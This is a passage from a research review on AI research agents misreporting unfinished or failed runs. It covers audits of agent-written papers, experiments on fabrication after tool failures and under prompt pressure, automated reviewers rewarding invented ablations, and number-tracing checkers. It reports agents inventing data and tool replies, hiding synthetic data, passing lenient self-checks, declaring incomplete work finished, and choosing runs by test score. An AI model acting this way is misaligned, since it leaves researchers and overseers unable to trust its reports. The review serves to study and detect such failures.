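| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| All | 21 | 68 | 85 | 90 |

Lee and colleagues describe the 114 submissions as not honest. That is stronger than the rubric supports, because a submission gets this label for failing a single question, and some questions concern poor method, such as using held-out test data during development. The strict threshold doesn't explain most of the failures, though. If submissions had to pass only 90% of the integrity questions, 31 would pass instead of 21, and six of the nine models would still have no passing submissions.

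Lee and colleagues found that 68 submissions, half of the total, falsely claimed that some work was complete. They don't divide these submissions by cause, and the categories overlap, so the figure doesn't give the number of unfinished runs or an upper limit on it.

The rate varies widely between models. Claude Opus 5 made such claims in 11 submissions and its successor, Opus 5.5, made them in two, on the same problems and with the same agent software, so a rate measured on one generation of models can be out of date by the next.

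Missing records make the count harder to interpret. In 128 submissions, required files or records were inadequate. The requirements included a plan dated before the evaluation runs, a training log for each seed and a record of attempted work. An auditor would need these files to identify an unfinished run. If the log for seed 4 is missing, the run may have crashed or never started, or the agent may have failed to save the log.

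### Missing runs in the logs

Lee and colleagues examined 64 trajectories to find out how the agents went wrong. The list of cases covers all of the nine models except GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 5 proposed the labels, and three of the researchers checked each one.

In 58 trajectories, the agent accepted a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement. In 21, it replaced required work without permission, using fewer experiments, an easier comparison or a narrower aim. This second behaviour is the closest to the agent stopping early. It appears in all five Kimi K3 trajectories but only one of the 12 from GPT-5.6 Sol.

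In 34 trajectories, the agent recognised that it had missed an objective and either documented the shortfall or continued with a weaker solution. This can be honest. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol found that its method missed an efficiency target and did worse than the baseline on three further materials, and it focused its paper on those results. The submission fell short of the task, but it shouldn't be counted as a concealed failure.

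Several published logs, all from Claude Opus 4.8, show in detail how missing runs can go unnoticed. In one project, the agent had to adapt a method for simulating quantum systems to chips with restricted connections between qubits. The task required four benchmarks on each of two chip layouts, or eight combinations. The agent skipped two of the most computationally demanding ones. It argued that its method was equivalent to an existing one on the layout involved, and wrote a script that filled the gaps with results it already had for the existing method.

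The argument may be sound, since the agent had confirmed it by running two other benchmarks on the same layout. The agent recorded the substitution in its log of attempts. However, its completion check listed all eight combinations but tested only the four on the other layout. The agent marked both layouts as passed in its summary and also wrote that no data was missing. If the paper's table doesn't label the two copied entries, they are misattributed numbers. The comments by Lee and colleagues don't settle whether the table labels them.

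In a second project, the agent overstated how many runs it had finished, but the error did not affect the average. The agent was comparing ways to choose measurements in automated experiments, with ten seeds for each method. One baseline was a fixed grid with no randomness, so the agent ran it once. The agent's log shows that a command to count the finished runs printed 1 for the grid and 10 for each of the other methods. Soon afterwards, the agent declared the logs complete for all five methods with ten seeds each. Nine more runs of the grid would have given the same number.

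In a third project, on predicting the energies of molecules, the agent interpreted an ablation before the runs had finished. It drafted an explanation saying the ablation ruled out one possible cause of an effect, then wrote a script to wait for the remaining result files before rebuilding the paper. The agent later noted that the outcome "inverts what I had drafted" and corrected the text. If the session had ended a few hours earlier, the paper could have confidently stated a wrong conclusion based on unfinished runs.

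In a plasma simulation project, one agent did save the exit status of each run, and in its last check it counted how many of the 73 runs had returned zero. Lee and colleagues still labelled the trajectory an example of lenient checking. The paper's own validation test had failed on two of its four points for one measure, and the agent had presented another test as the correct one.

### A contestant as judge

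GPT-6 Astra answered the rubric questions for all 135 submissions, including its own 15, and it also ranked first. Lee and colleagues had it grade each submission four times and counted a question as passed only if at least three of the four runs passed it.

Lee and colleagues chose GPT-6 Astra as the judge for its consistency. In a test on 52 submissions, it reached the same integrity verdict in all four runs for 86.5% of them, against 69.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. But a judge can consistently favour its own work. Lee and colleagues don't report which submissions the second judge passed, so readers can't tell whether GPT-6 Astra would still have come first under a judge from another company.

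The comparison with human experts supports the scientific grades more than the integrity counts. The scientists read anonymous papers by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but none by GPT-6 Astra. In all 41 cases, they agreed with the judge on whether the paper had met its research goal. Agreement was 83% on major weaknesses that the rubrics covered. The scientists answered questions about the papers' goals, weaknesses and scientific quality, but weren't asked to compare the papers with the logs.

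ResearchArena offers some outside evidence that the ranking is plausible, since its human inspectors also found far fewer mismatches in papers by OpenAI's agent than in those by the other two. However, the inspectors had read reviews by the same agent, which had flagged more fabricated results than either of the other reviewers. ResearchArena used older models and different tasks, so it can't confirm GPT-6 Astra's 11 passes out of 15. A later re-analysis of the judgments, discussed below with ways of tracing numbers, also bears on that result.

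## Tests of why agents write over a failed run

Audits count the false claims in papers, but they can't show why an agent made them. There are three main explanations. The model writing the paper may have no record that a run failed. It may have that record, but also instructions that require a finished paper. Or automated reviewers may ask for more results and give higher scores to papers that add them, whether or not the results are real.

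Missing information, pressure and reviewer feedback could all contribute to the same paper, but they lead to different predictions. If the cause is missing information, a writer that learns of two crashed seeds should report them. If it is pressure, the writer may hide crashes it knows about, and softer instructions should lead it to disclose more of them. If it is feedback, invented results should appear after a reviewer asks for them.

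A direct test of the effect of missing information would be easy to design. Researchers could give a writing model a plan for five seeds and the scores from three, mention the two crashes in only half of the trials, and count how many papers in each half claim five seeds. Nobody appears to have published such a test as of October 2026. The closest experiments involve agents that call a tool, such as a database, and then answer a question.

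### When a tool reports its own failure

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,024 questions that an agent can answer only by calling a tool, such as a request for the balance of a fictional bank account. The tool always fails, either by returning an error or timeout message or by returning the status "ok" with a value that is missing, corrupted or blacked out. An answer counts as dishonest if it gives a value without a warning, or if it blames a made-up restriction such as a privacy policy. The main results come from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 688 questions that matched the tool's stated purpose.

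With a prompt like those used in commercial products, 14.1% of answers were dishonest. The rate was zero in the 172 cases with an error or timeout message, but 45.3% when the status was "ok" and the value was blacked out. This strongly supports the missing-information explanation, at least for simple questions.

In a further test, Sethi and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt requiring the model to write whether the retrieval was OK or FAILED before answering. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. The sentence added no facts about the tool, so the model must have been able to recognise most of these failures from the tool's reply alone. In a weaker sense, then, information can also be missing when the model has it but doesn't use it.

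Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, used longer tasks that are more like research. Their agents worked with real files, databases and a command line, and every task had another route to the answer if one tool failed. Four models made 2,100 attempts with a planned fault. Another model graded each final answer as correct, an honest failure or fabricated. The "fabricated" label covers any wrong answer that the agent states as fact, including an honest mistake.

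| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Fabricated, as a share of attempts without a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% | 63% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% | 37% |
| Nonzero exit status | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% | 25% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% | 16% |

The last column is calculated from the other three and adjusts for some faults being easier to get around than others. For example, repeating a call succeeds half the time after a timeout but never after a denied permission.

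Partial data caused the most trouble. In one case, a truncated read returned half the rows of a sales table. The agent added those rows correctly but reported the sum, 32,000, as total revenue, which was actually 48,750. A script that averages only three of five seeds makes the same kind of error. Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for accepting faulty data as valid and building an answer on it. In their comparison, which varied only the content returned at the point of failure, misleading partial data led to fabrication in 35.2% of attempts, far more often than a denial of access did.

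More than a third of the timeout attempts without a correct answer ended in fabrication even though the failure was visible, whereas agents in Sethi and colleagues' study were almost always honest about visible failures. The fabrication label is broad, so it may include some agents that tried another route and made a mistake. The two studies also tested different models. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), a benchmark that shows a model a failed tool call and then judges its final report, similarly warns that a model can falsely claim success after a visible failure.

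Kaynar and colleagues found that agents fabricated in 7.0% of attempts when they repeated a visibly failing call three or more times, compared with 20.7% when they repeated it once or not at all. They suggest that agents that notice a problem mostly end up honest. But the second group includes attempts with partial data, where no call visibly fails, so part of the difference comes from the type of fault.

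### Research tasks with something missing

A test for pressure must give the agent a task that it can see it can't complete. Yang, Liu and Xu (2026), in *SciIntegrity-Bench*, built 33 scenarios, three for each of 11 kinds of research misconduct. They describe admitting failure as the only correct response in every scenario. Seven models attempted each scenario once, for 231 runs in total. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3.5, GLM 5 Pro and Kimi 2.5 Pro. Each worked in a simple agent program that let it run code, edit files, write a report, and end the attempt with a "done" or "quit" command.

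None of the scenarios involves a crashed or timed-out run. The closest ones leave out something the analysis needs. In the three missing-data scenarios, the agent has to recommend machine maintenance from a sensor file that contains only column headings, forecast a year of electricity demand from one week of readings, and describe layers of the ocean from measurements with many blanks. Three others require particular tools. In one, the agent must use a specific commercial language model to analyse interviews but has no access key for it.

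Claude reported loading 2,400 rows from the empty sensor file. It named four machines that were not in the data and wrote a maintenance schedule for them. In the interview scenario, Qwen made up a reply from the commercial model, including a message ID and usage figures, and then reported the reply's themes as if the call had succeeded. A lack of information does not explain these cases well, because the agents had to invent the missing input themselves.

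Human annotators labelled each attempt using a checklist written in advance. "Fail" means explicit misconduct, and "Flawed" means poor or incomplete work without misconduct. The counts below are calculated from the rates and totals that Yang and colleagues report.

| Kind of scenario | Attempts | Fail | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required tools or procedures | 21 | 7 | 13 |
| Missing data | 21 | 7 | 10 |
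| Gaps in a written procedure | 21 | 5 | 8 |
| Correlation mistaken for cause | 21 | 4 | 7 |
| Odd data, overconfident conclusions or untraceable totals | 63 | 11 | 5 |
| Easy benchmarks, test-set leaks, selective metrics or simplified methods | 84 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 231 | 36 | 43 |

The headline rate of 34.2% combines the last two columns. Misconduct alone occurred in 15.6% of attempts, so the claim in the paper's introduction that about one task in three led to fabrication or misrepresentation is overstated. Kimi accounted for 12 of the 36 failures and Claude for one.

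The overall failure rate also depends on the mix of scenarios, because an agent can complete some of them honestly. For instance, one of the simplified-method scenarios asks for a precisely defined index of a data series, which takes a few lines of code. The low failure rate there is little evidence of what agents do when the full experiment is too slow for the time limit.

### Removing the pressure from the prompt

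Under the standard prompt, an agent could not give up without disobeying part of its instructions. The prompt forbade stopping because of "errors, missing data, or uncertainty" and required the agent to keep working until a full report existed. The description of the quit command allowed its use for unsolvable tasks but called the outcome a "project failure".

Yang and colleagues repeated the three missing-data scenarios with and without the instructions that discouraged stopping. Every model attempted each scenario three times under both prompts.

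| Outcome | With pressure | Without pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Agent used synthetic data | 36 of 63 (57.1%) | 35 of 63 (55.6%) |
| Agent used synthetic data and didn't disclose it | 13 of 63 (20.6%) | 2 of 63 (3.2%) |

Removing the pressure hardly changed how often agents made up data, but among the attempts with synthetic data, the share that hid it fell from 36% to 6%. This is the best available evidence for the pressure explanation, though it applies only to concealment.

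The size of the effect is uncertain. Three of the attempts without pressure, all by GLM, only partially disclosed the synthetic data, and counting them as undisclosed would raise the number of undisclosed cases without pressure from two to five. The sensor file with no data accounts for 10 of the 13 undisclosed cases under pressure. Most models also handled synthetic data the same way each time they repeated a scenario, so the 63 attempts amount to far fewer independent tests. The researchers did the labelling themselves and didn't measure how well annotators agreed.

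Yang and colleagues conclude that models have an internal drive to complete tasks, which they attribute to training that rewards continuing over stopping. The experiment didn't vary the training, so this remains a hypothesis. An agent that finds an empty file might also take it for a template and build a demonstration with sample data, which would be fairly harmless if the report said so clearly. But agents often mentioned a problem in a limitations section and left their main findings unchanged.

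According to the abstract, all seven models generated synthetic data, but in the detailed results GPT-5.2 didn't do so in any of its 18 attempts. In the electricity scenario, no model did so under pressure, probably because there was a real week of readings to analyse. An experiment with three finished seeds out of five is more like that scenario than the one with the empty file, so an agent writing it up is more likely to overstate what the real data can support than to make data up.

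Other evidence on pressure is less clear. Sethi and colleagues also tested prompts that come with popular agent software, and the highest rate of dishonest answers, 24.7%, occurred under the prompt that most firmly demands a final answer. But they used a different test procedure for that prompt, and the prompts differ in other ways. Qiu and colleagues suggest another cause for the invented data in their physics tasks: agents may drift from their original instructions over a long debugging session. If so, repeating the ban on invented data might help more than softening the demand for a report, but they didn't test this.

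### When reviewers ask for more experiments

The main evidence for feedback as a cause comes from *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025), in which the developers of a research system at the University of Tokyo describe their pipeline. The system starts from a published paper and its code, changes the method until it outperforms the original, runs ablations and writes a new paper. Automated reviewers then comment on the draft and the writing agent revises it, over three rounds.

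When a reviewer commented that the ablation studies were insufficient, the writing agent often added ablations that nobody had run, and the review score went up. The reviewer saw only the paper, and so couldn't tell that the ablations were invented.

Miyai and colleagues tried two remedies. They told the writer not to invent data or results when a comment asked for a new experiment, and they gave it a structured summary of the real experiments with their settings and outcomes. They observed that, despite the instruction, the writer still tended to invent results unless it also had enough correct information. They did not support this with a measured comparison, as they give no rates of invention before and after the remedies and no figures for each remedy on its own.

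If they are right, feedback and missing information work together. A writer can answer a demanding reviewer from detailed real results, but without them has little to add except invention. Even with both remedies, the developers found that at least two of the three papers they selected for release described experiments that had never been run. These descriptions were in supporting analyses, where readers are less likely to notice a false claim than in the main results.

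Other instructions in the system discouraged openness. If a reviewer asked for an experiment that the data couldn't support, the writer was told to try presenting the gap as a strength or a deliberate choice, and to admit that it was outside the study's scope only as a last resort. The general writing guide told the writer to report negative results truthfully but ruled out a limitations section, so a writer that knew about two crashed seeds would have had no obvious place to mention them.

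Miyai and colleagues found that two unselected papers based on one of the original studies scored 6.25 and 6.50, above the 6 for the version they chose, but contained more hallucinated numbers and claims. Two papers can't establish a pattern, but other studies confirm that automated reviewers are easy to mislead. *BadScientist* (2025) found that these reviewers accepted fabricated papers at high rates and often recommended acceptance even after raising integrity concerns. Real papers can also score higher after changes that add no research. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), a single automated rewrite of 60 conference papers raised their AI review scores by an average of 0.45 points. *Review Arcade* (2026) reports that superficial edits raised the overall score of 36% of papers.

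These three studies show that false or cosmetic additions can be rewarded, but not that writing agents invent results to get the reward. Agent Laboratory keeps the highest-scoring draft, which could favour false claims even if the writing agent never responded to the reward.

Feedback can also prevent false reports if the reviewer checks the underlying work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found five cases where subagents, which carried out parts of a project, hallucinated or misrepresented results. A supervising agent instructed to double-check their work caught all five before the final draft. The study didn't include a comparison without those instructions, so it doesn't show how much they helped.

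Agents can invent data without reviewer feedback, as the agent in Run 101 did. Feedback's link to unfinished runs is also indirect. Nobody had started the ablations invented in the Tokyo system, so they hadn't crashed or timed out. A reviewer's objection to three seeds could plausibly lead a writer to change the number to five, but Miyai and colleagues don't report such a case.

### Why a false sentence doesn't show intent

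If two of five seeds crashed, a paper that claims results from five seeds is wrong whether the agent writing it saw only the plan, overlooked a crash report in its input, or knew about the crashes and hid them. Only the last case is deception in the usual sense.

Audits of papers mostly measure accuracy. *Beyond fabrication* points out that researchers can measure honesty, meaning whether a model states what it believes, separately from accuracy. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) defines false success as a mismatch between an agent's claim and the actual state of the system, regardless of intent. It found higher rates of false success on easier tasks, where agents claimed completion after very little exploration. Carelessness explains this pattern better than an attempt to cover up a difficult failure.

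Two results from the tool experiments also suggest that many false answers aren't deliberate. Sethi and colleagues required the model to declare whether retrieval had worked, and at least 99.7% of its declarations were accurate, even though it could have written "OK" and continued with a false answer. Kaynar and colleagues found that fabrication rose by 8.3 percentage points when they removed the models' step-by-step reasoning. If the models were mostly using that reasoning to plan a deception, removing it should have reduced fabrication.

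The undisclosed synthetic data in the missing-data scenarios is harder to excuse as an oversight, because an agent that has just written a script to generate sensor readings has that script in its recent output. Yang and colleagues describe such scripts, and Qwen's fake reply, as a "false audit trail" that the agents constructed to resist checking. The files can't prove that purpose, since programmers also write realistic mock replies to test their code. The comparison of prompts is better evidence. The same models usually disclosed synthetic data when the instructions let them stop, and hid it more often when the instructions didn't. This suggests that the models could disclose the problem and that the instructions affected whether they did, but it doesn't establish that they aimed to mislead readers. Settling that would require knowing what information the writer had and how its text changes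 when the information or the instructions change, which a finished paper doesn't show.

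## Ways to trace a reported number to its run

A finished paper doesn't show which run produced its numbers, so somebody has to open the artifacts to find out. Methods range from a language model that reads the logs to a simple program that looks up each number in the result files.

### How much the logs help

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much access to logs and code helps an auditor detect faults. They collected research projects produced by Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2 and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge whether each project contained a particular fault. The model received the paper, a description of the task and rules for spotting the fault in both settings, and also received the logs and code in one of them.

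The four faults were choosing unsuitably easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, picking a flattering metric, and trying several methods on the test data but reporting only the best (post-hoc selection). Each fault had 200 cases, 100 with the fault and 100 without.

| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
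| Unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

Random guessing would score 50% on these cases, so the paper alone gave the model almost no help. The artifacts helped a lot, but a 30% false alarm rate is high. If ten papers in a hundred had a fault, this auditor would correctly flag about eight of them and wrongly flag 27 of the other 90.

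None of the four faults is an unfinished run, so the accuracies don't show how well the auditor would detect two crashed seeds. Post-hoc selection comes closest because it also leaves runs out of the paper. The auditor caught 32% of those cases from the paper alone and 67% with the artifacts. A crash might be easier to catch, since it often leaves an error message. Some of the faults were also artificial. To create data leakage, for example, Luo and colleagues edited the systems' code and then altered the logs to match.

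The same study also found a problem that the researchers had not planted, one closer to an unfinished run. To test for leakage, they flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a method without leakage could score at most about 80% or 70%. AI Scientist-v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. In those three and two others, it had used only part of the data provided or generated its own. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs, in one case to speed up training, and neither paper disclosed it. These scripts finished, but they didn't run the evaluation the task specified.

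An auditor with access to the logs can still miss the relevant line. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a test in which agents searched the records of several research systems for evidence against false claims. One report, by a system called Kosmos, gave a dataset's coverage of one wavelength band as 58.7%, when the true figure was 44.3%. Only three of six auditors running GPT-5.6 Sol noticed the error. The dataset's summary didn't contain the true figure but pointed to another output that did.

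There are also better detectors that need only the paper. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) looks for tables whose numbers don't fit their text the way real results do, and reports few false alarms on a collection of AI-fabricated tables. But it is designed to find invented numbers, and an average over only the three seeds that finished comes from real results, so it would probably pass.

### Checking every number with a coding agent

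Chen, Zhao and colleagues moved from judging whole papers to judging single numbers in *FABSCORE* (2026). Hui Chen, the lead researcher, also led the MLR-Bench study. Their method, FabScore, gives a coding agent the paper and its code, and the agent works through four stages.

It first lists the figures and every numerical result in the tables and the results section. It then settles the claims it can by reading the code and any stored output, and runs the code for the rest. Finally, it gives each claim one of six verdicts. The shares in the table come from 6,978 claims in 144 papers.

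| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The code, stored output or a new run supports the claim | 50.0% |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from the data in the paper | 1.4% |
| Experiment fabrication | The code carries out a different procedure | 16.8% |
| Result fabrication | The paper's number differs from the code's output | 3.0% |
| No code files | The agent finds no relevant code | 28.8%, together with the row below |
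| Insufficient evidence | Relevant code exists, but not enough to decide | See above |

If a claim has several faults, the agent records the one that comes earliest in the experiment, so wrong data takes priority over a wrong procedure or a wrong result. "Fabrication" here covers much more than results that no run produced. It also includes an incorrect formula, or a real score from run 4 that the paper attributes to run 5.

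The overall fabrication rate of 21.2% hides large differences between sources.

| Source | Papers | Claims the agent couldn't check | Fabricated claims | Papers with any fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first AI Scientist | 30 | 3.6% | 14% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Bench's pipeline | 30 | 7.4% | 51% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 68.5% | 12% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 16.5% | 54% | 81.5% |
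| FARS | 30 | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

The accepted conference papers have a low rate of fabricated claims mainly because the agent couldn't check most of their numbers. Of the claims it settled, 37% were fabricated. The FARS result, three papers out of 30 (10%), is consistent with the volunteer reviewers' complaints about fabricated results in 5% to 15% of papers.

To test the method, six researchers examined the 144 fabrications that Claude Code had flagged in 30 papers and confirmed 142, a precision of 98.6%. They didn't look for fabrications it had missed, but a comparison with Codex suggests that it missed many. Codex flagged 337 claims in the same papers, and the researchers confirmed 270. If the two agents divided the papers into claims in roughly the same way, Claude Code found at most about half of the fabrications. Chen, Zhao and colleagues used Claude Code for their main results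 because it made fewer false accusations, so 21.2% is more likely to be too low than too high by their own definition.

The researchers also didn't check the "verified" verdicts. An agent that can read the paper may copy its numbers instead of reproducing them. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) cites a social science benchmark in which checking agents sometimes returned the original paper's figures when missing materials made reproduction impossible.

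FabScore is still much better placed than a reader of the paper to find these problems. It found 1,027 fabricated claims in the conference papers, and the conference's AI reviewers had criticised only 142 of them.

The instructions for listing claims tell the agent to skip experimental settings, such as "3 random seeds" and "trained for 100 epochs". This is the most important detail for unfinished runs, because it means the agent won't list a false statement that five seeds finished as a separate claim. The agent might still notice the missing seeds when it checks the average, but it isn't required to count them.

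The results include crashes but don't count them separately. The agent should label a claim as experiment fabrication if the script crashes because of a basic defect. If the check times out or lacks a GPU, the agent should record an error and not blame the paper. A language model later sorted the fabrications by cause and attributed 3.5% of the 1,174 experiment fabrications, or about 41 claims, to bugs that crashed the code or quietly broke it. As in the audit by Meng and colleagues, a script that crashes during a check may have worked on the original machine. Of the 206 result fabrications, 85.9% contradicted a stored log or result file. Some of those could involve unfinished runs, but the category also contains mislabelled runs and copying errors.

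### Real numbers from the wrong place

FabScore groups invented and misattributed numbers together, but *Beyond fabrication*, by Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, separates them, using the 135 submissions to the benchmark *Into the Unknown*.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues began with the official judge's reasons for failing submissions. They examined each of the 2,376 integrity questions in all 540 published judgments, four for each submission. The judge failed 52% of the questions on whether the paper matched the code, 38% of those on whether the paper's numbers could be traced, and 26% of those on what work the agent had carried out, but only 1% of those on hard-coded values.

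The judge's written explanations include two cases that look like unfinished runs. One paper claimed 400 training epochs when the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten seeds when the agent had run nine. Alfaqeeh and colleagues give these as typical examples of a mismatch between the paper and the work, but don't count the failures of this kind.

They then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Setting aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors left 211 results.

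| Label | Meaning | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A result file gives this value for the quantity in the paper | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value exists, but for another experiment, metric, run or statistic | 47 |
| Not found | No available file supports the value | 6 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were real values in the wrong place. The sample contained a higher proportion of easily traced numbers than a typical paper does, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%.

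Some of the errors look accidental. One paper gave a multiplier of 1.57 for the number of operations in a quantum circuit, but the only matching value in the files was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds. Other papers reported a standard deviation as a mean, or credited the new method with the baseline's score.

In one recurring error, a paper reported an average over three seeds, but the number was the result of a single seed. Two of the three runs may have crashed, or all three may have finished and the agent copied the wrong line. The labels don't distinguish between these two cases.

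An agent may have calculated a "not found" number while writing and never saved it, or taken it from earlier literature, so the label doesn't mean the number was invented. Both annotators belonged to the research team. They agreed on 93.8% of the 48 numbers they labelled separately, after one annotator had revised four labels to fit the written rules. When that annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the first labels, only 75% matched. All the changes were towards "wrong source", so the study may slightly understate misattribution.

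Automatically searching the agent's files for a reported number rarely catches unsupported numbers, because most of them appear somewhere in the files. The search accepted between 87% and 95% of the numbers that the annotators had judged unsupported.

### A program that checks the context as well

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a checker that also tests whether the number belongs to the result in the paper. It uses no language model, so it gives the same answer every time.

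The checker collects each number in the paper that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent. It stores the words around the number, or the row label, column heading and caption if the number is in a table. Then it collects every value in the result files and logs, and stores the file path and any labels attached to the value. It ignores the agent's code and notes, because a number there isn't evidence that an experiment produced it.

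The value match comes first. A value in the files matches if it rounds to the number in the paper. For a number with d decimal places, this means

|value in the file − number in the paper| ≤ ½ × 10^(−d)

For a percentage, the checker also tries multiplying the value in the file by 100, so that 0.0804 matches 8.04%.

Each match then gets a context score, which measures how many words the two contexts share:

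score = shared words / (√(distinct words in both contexts together) × √(words in the paper's context))

Suppose the paper's context has nine words, the file's context has ten, and they share three. There are 16 distinct words, so the score is 3 / (4 × 3) = 0.25. If the file's context had 58 words and still shared only three, the score would fall to 3 / (8 × 3) = 0.125. Long, general contexts that overlap with almost anything therefore score lower. The checker requires a score of at least 0.12.

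A wrong number can still score well by chance if the files contain many similar values with similar labels. The checker therefore repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are false values close to the real one. They differ from it by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units in the last decimal place, in either direction. For 0.8749, they run from 0.8739 to 0.8759. The checker then calculates

p = (1 + decoys that score at least as high) / (1 + number of decoys)

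and requires p to be at most 0.1. With ten decoys, the real number has to beat them all, because a single tie gives 2/11, or 0.18.

The checker certifies a number that passes both tests. If a number's value appears in the files but the number fails either test, the checker labels it unattributed. If the value doesn't appear at all, or appears only in bulk data such as a long list of raw measurements, the checker labels the number untraced.

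In the study, one paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits for half of a quantum chain. An output file contained the value 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". The context score was 0.38 and no decoy scored as high, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder, a network that compresses its input. That value occurred 24 times in the agent's files, so a plain search would have accepted it. The best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, just under the threshold, so the checker left the number unattributed. The annotators, who hadn't seen the verdicts, labelled the entropy traceable and the encoder result wrong-source.

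### Few false certificates, many missing ones

The checker certified 85 of the 211 results, and the annotators had judged 78 of those 85 traceable (92%, 95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed the thresholds before labelling anything, so they couldn't have tuned them to the labels.

The context score accounted for nearly all of the improvement over a plain search, and it was right 92% of the time even without the decoys. The decoys protect against a rarer error. When the researchers tested values they knew were wrong, the context score alone would have certified 18.9% of them, and adding the decoys cut this to 1.3%. This matters if an agent has invented a number that happens to be close to a real one.

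However, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that the checker certifies only 23% of the results in a paper, after correcting for how they drew the sample. Most of the results it didn't certify were still traceable: 72% in the first set of submissions and 57% in a later, held-out set. A journal that rejected papers over uncertified numbers would mostly be punishing agents for long sentences and vague file labels. In one group of 37 traceable results that the checker missed, 13 had the right match but a context score just below the threshold, often because the sentence contained several numbers.

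Given the same evidence, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 recognised more of the traceable results than the checker did (95%), but it also accepted more of the unsupported ones, 19 of 53 compared with the checker's seven. Requiring both methods to accept a result works well. Among results that the researchers hadn't used for tuning, 52 passed both, and 51 of those were traceable.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then ran the checker on the whole benchmark. It ran out of time on 15 submissions, failed on two, and couldn't start on 16 that were too large to store. It finished on the other 102, three of which contained no suitable numbers. In the remaining 99, it certified on average 76% of the numbers in papers by GPT-6 Astra, 63% in those by GPT-5.6 Sol, and between 8% and 17% in those by each of the other seven models. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from only four of its 15 submissions.

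Claude Opus 5.5 had an unexpectedly low rate of 14%, although the official judge had rated its integrity almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that the two assessments differ because the judge, with only two or three questions per submission about tracing numbers, mostly examined headline results. They checked 14 of the uncertified numbers and found that some were traceable after all and others appeared in no file.

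### A more lenient judge

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and rubric. It passed 12 on integrity, while the official judge, GPT-6 Astra, which was also a contestant, had passed six. The judges disagreed on eight submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 was more lenient on seven of them.

| Developer of the agent | Submissions | Questions failed, GPT-6 Astra as judge | Questions failed, Claude Opus 5.5 as judge |
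|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Developers of open-weight models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents well ahead, so the lead doesn't seem to depend on using an OpenAI judge. The checker, which contains no model that could favour its own work, also ranked them highest. This makes GPT-6 Astra's first place more credible, though 30 submissions are too few to confirm the order of individual agents.

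The pass rate of 21 out of 135 depends heavily on the judge, and nobody has established which of the two judges is closer to a human expert. Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, which might be favouritism, but the difference between developers was small enough to be chance. It also ran in different agent software from the other judge, with different restrictions on reading files, so the model may not be the only reason for its leniency.

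### A number can be traceable and its run unfinished

Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out that their checker certifies where a number came from, not whether the experiment was sound. Given how the checker works, the same limit should apply to unfinished runs, although they didn't test this.

Suppose a training run prints a test accuracy of 0.6832 at epoch 40 of 100 and then runs out of memory, and the paper reports 68.32% as the final accuracy. The log counts as evidence, the value matches, and the log line and the paper probably share words such as "test" and "accuracy". No decoy is likely to do better. The checker would then certify the number, because it doesn't read the exit status or test whether the log reaches epoch 100.

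Missing seeds could get past the checker just as easily. In the earlier example of 72.0 ± 1.0, an averaging script might read only three of the five expected results and save 72.0 and 1.0 to a summary file. The checker could certify both numbers, since they match what the script calculated. The reported number of seeds would be false, but the checker skips whole numbers because most of them are counts, indices or years. FabScore also leaves out seed counts, though for a different reason.

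A report's numbers can also match its artifacts even when comparisons are missing. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes an audit that compared a generated report's metrics, settings and code names with its artifacts. The audit found no substantive mismatch, but it couldn't resolve the report's incomplete comparisons between system components.

This kind of tracing also can't show whether a run was chosen for its result. Luo and colleagues gave AI Scientist-v2 five candidate experiments to choose from, then reversed their test scores without changing the training and validation scores. The system had never chosen the candidate with the worst training and validation results, but it did so in 49% of trials once that candidate had the best test score. A paper based on that choice would report a real number from a finished run and omit the runs that weren't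 chosen.

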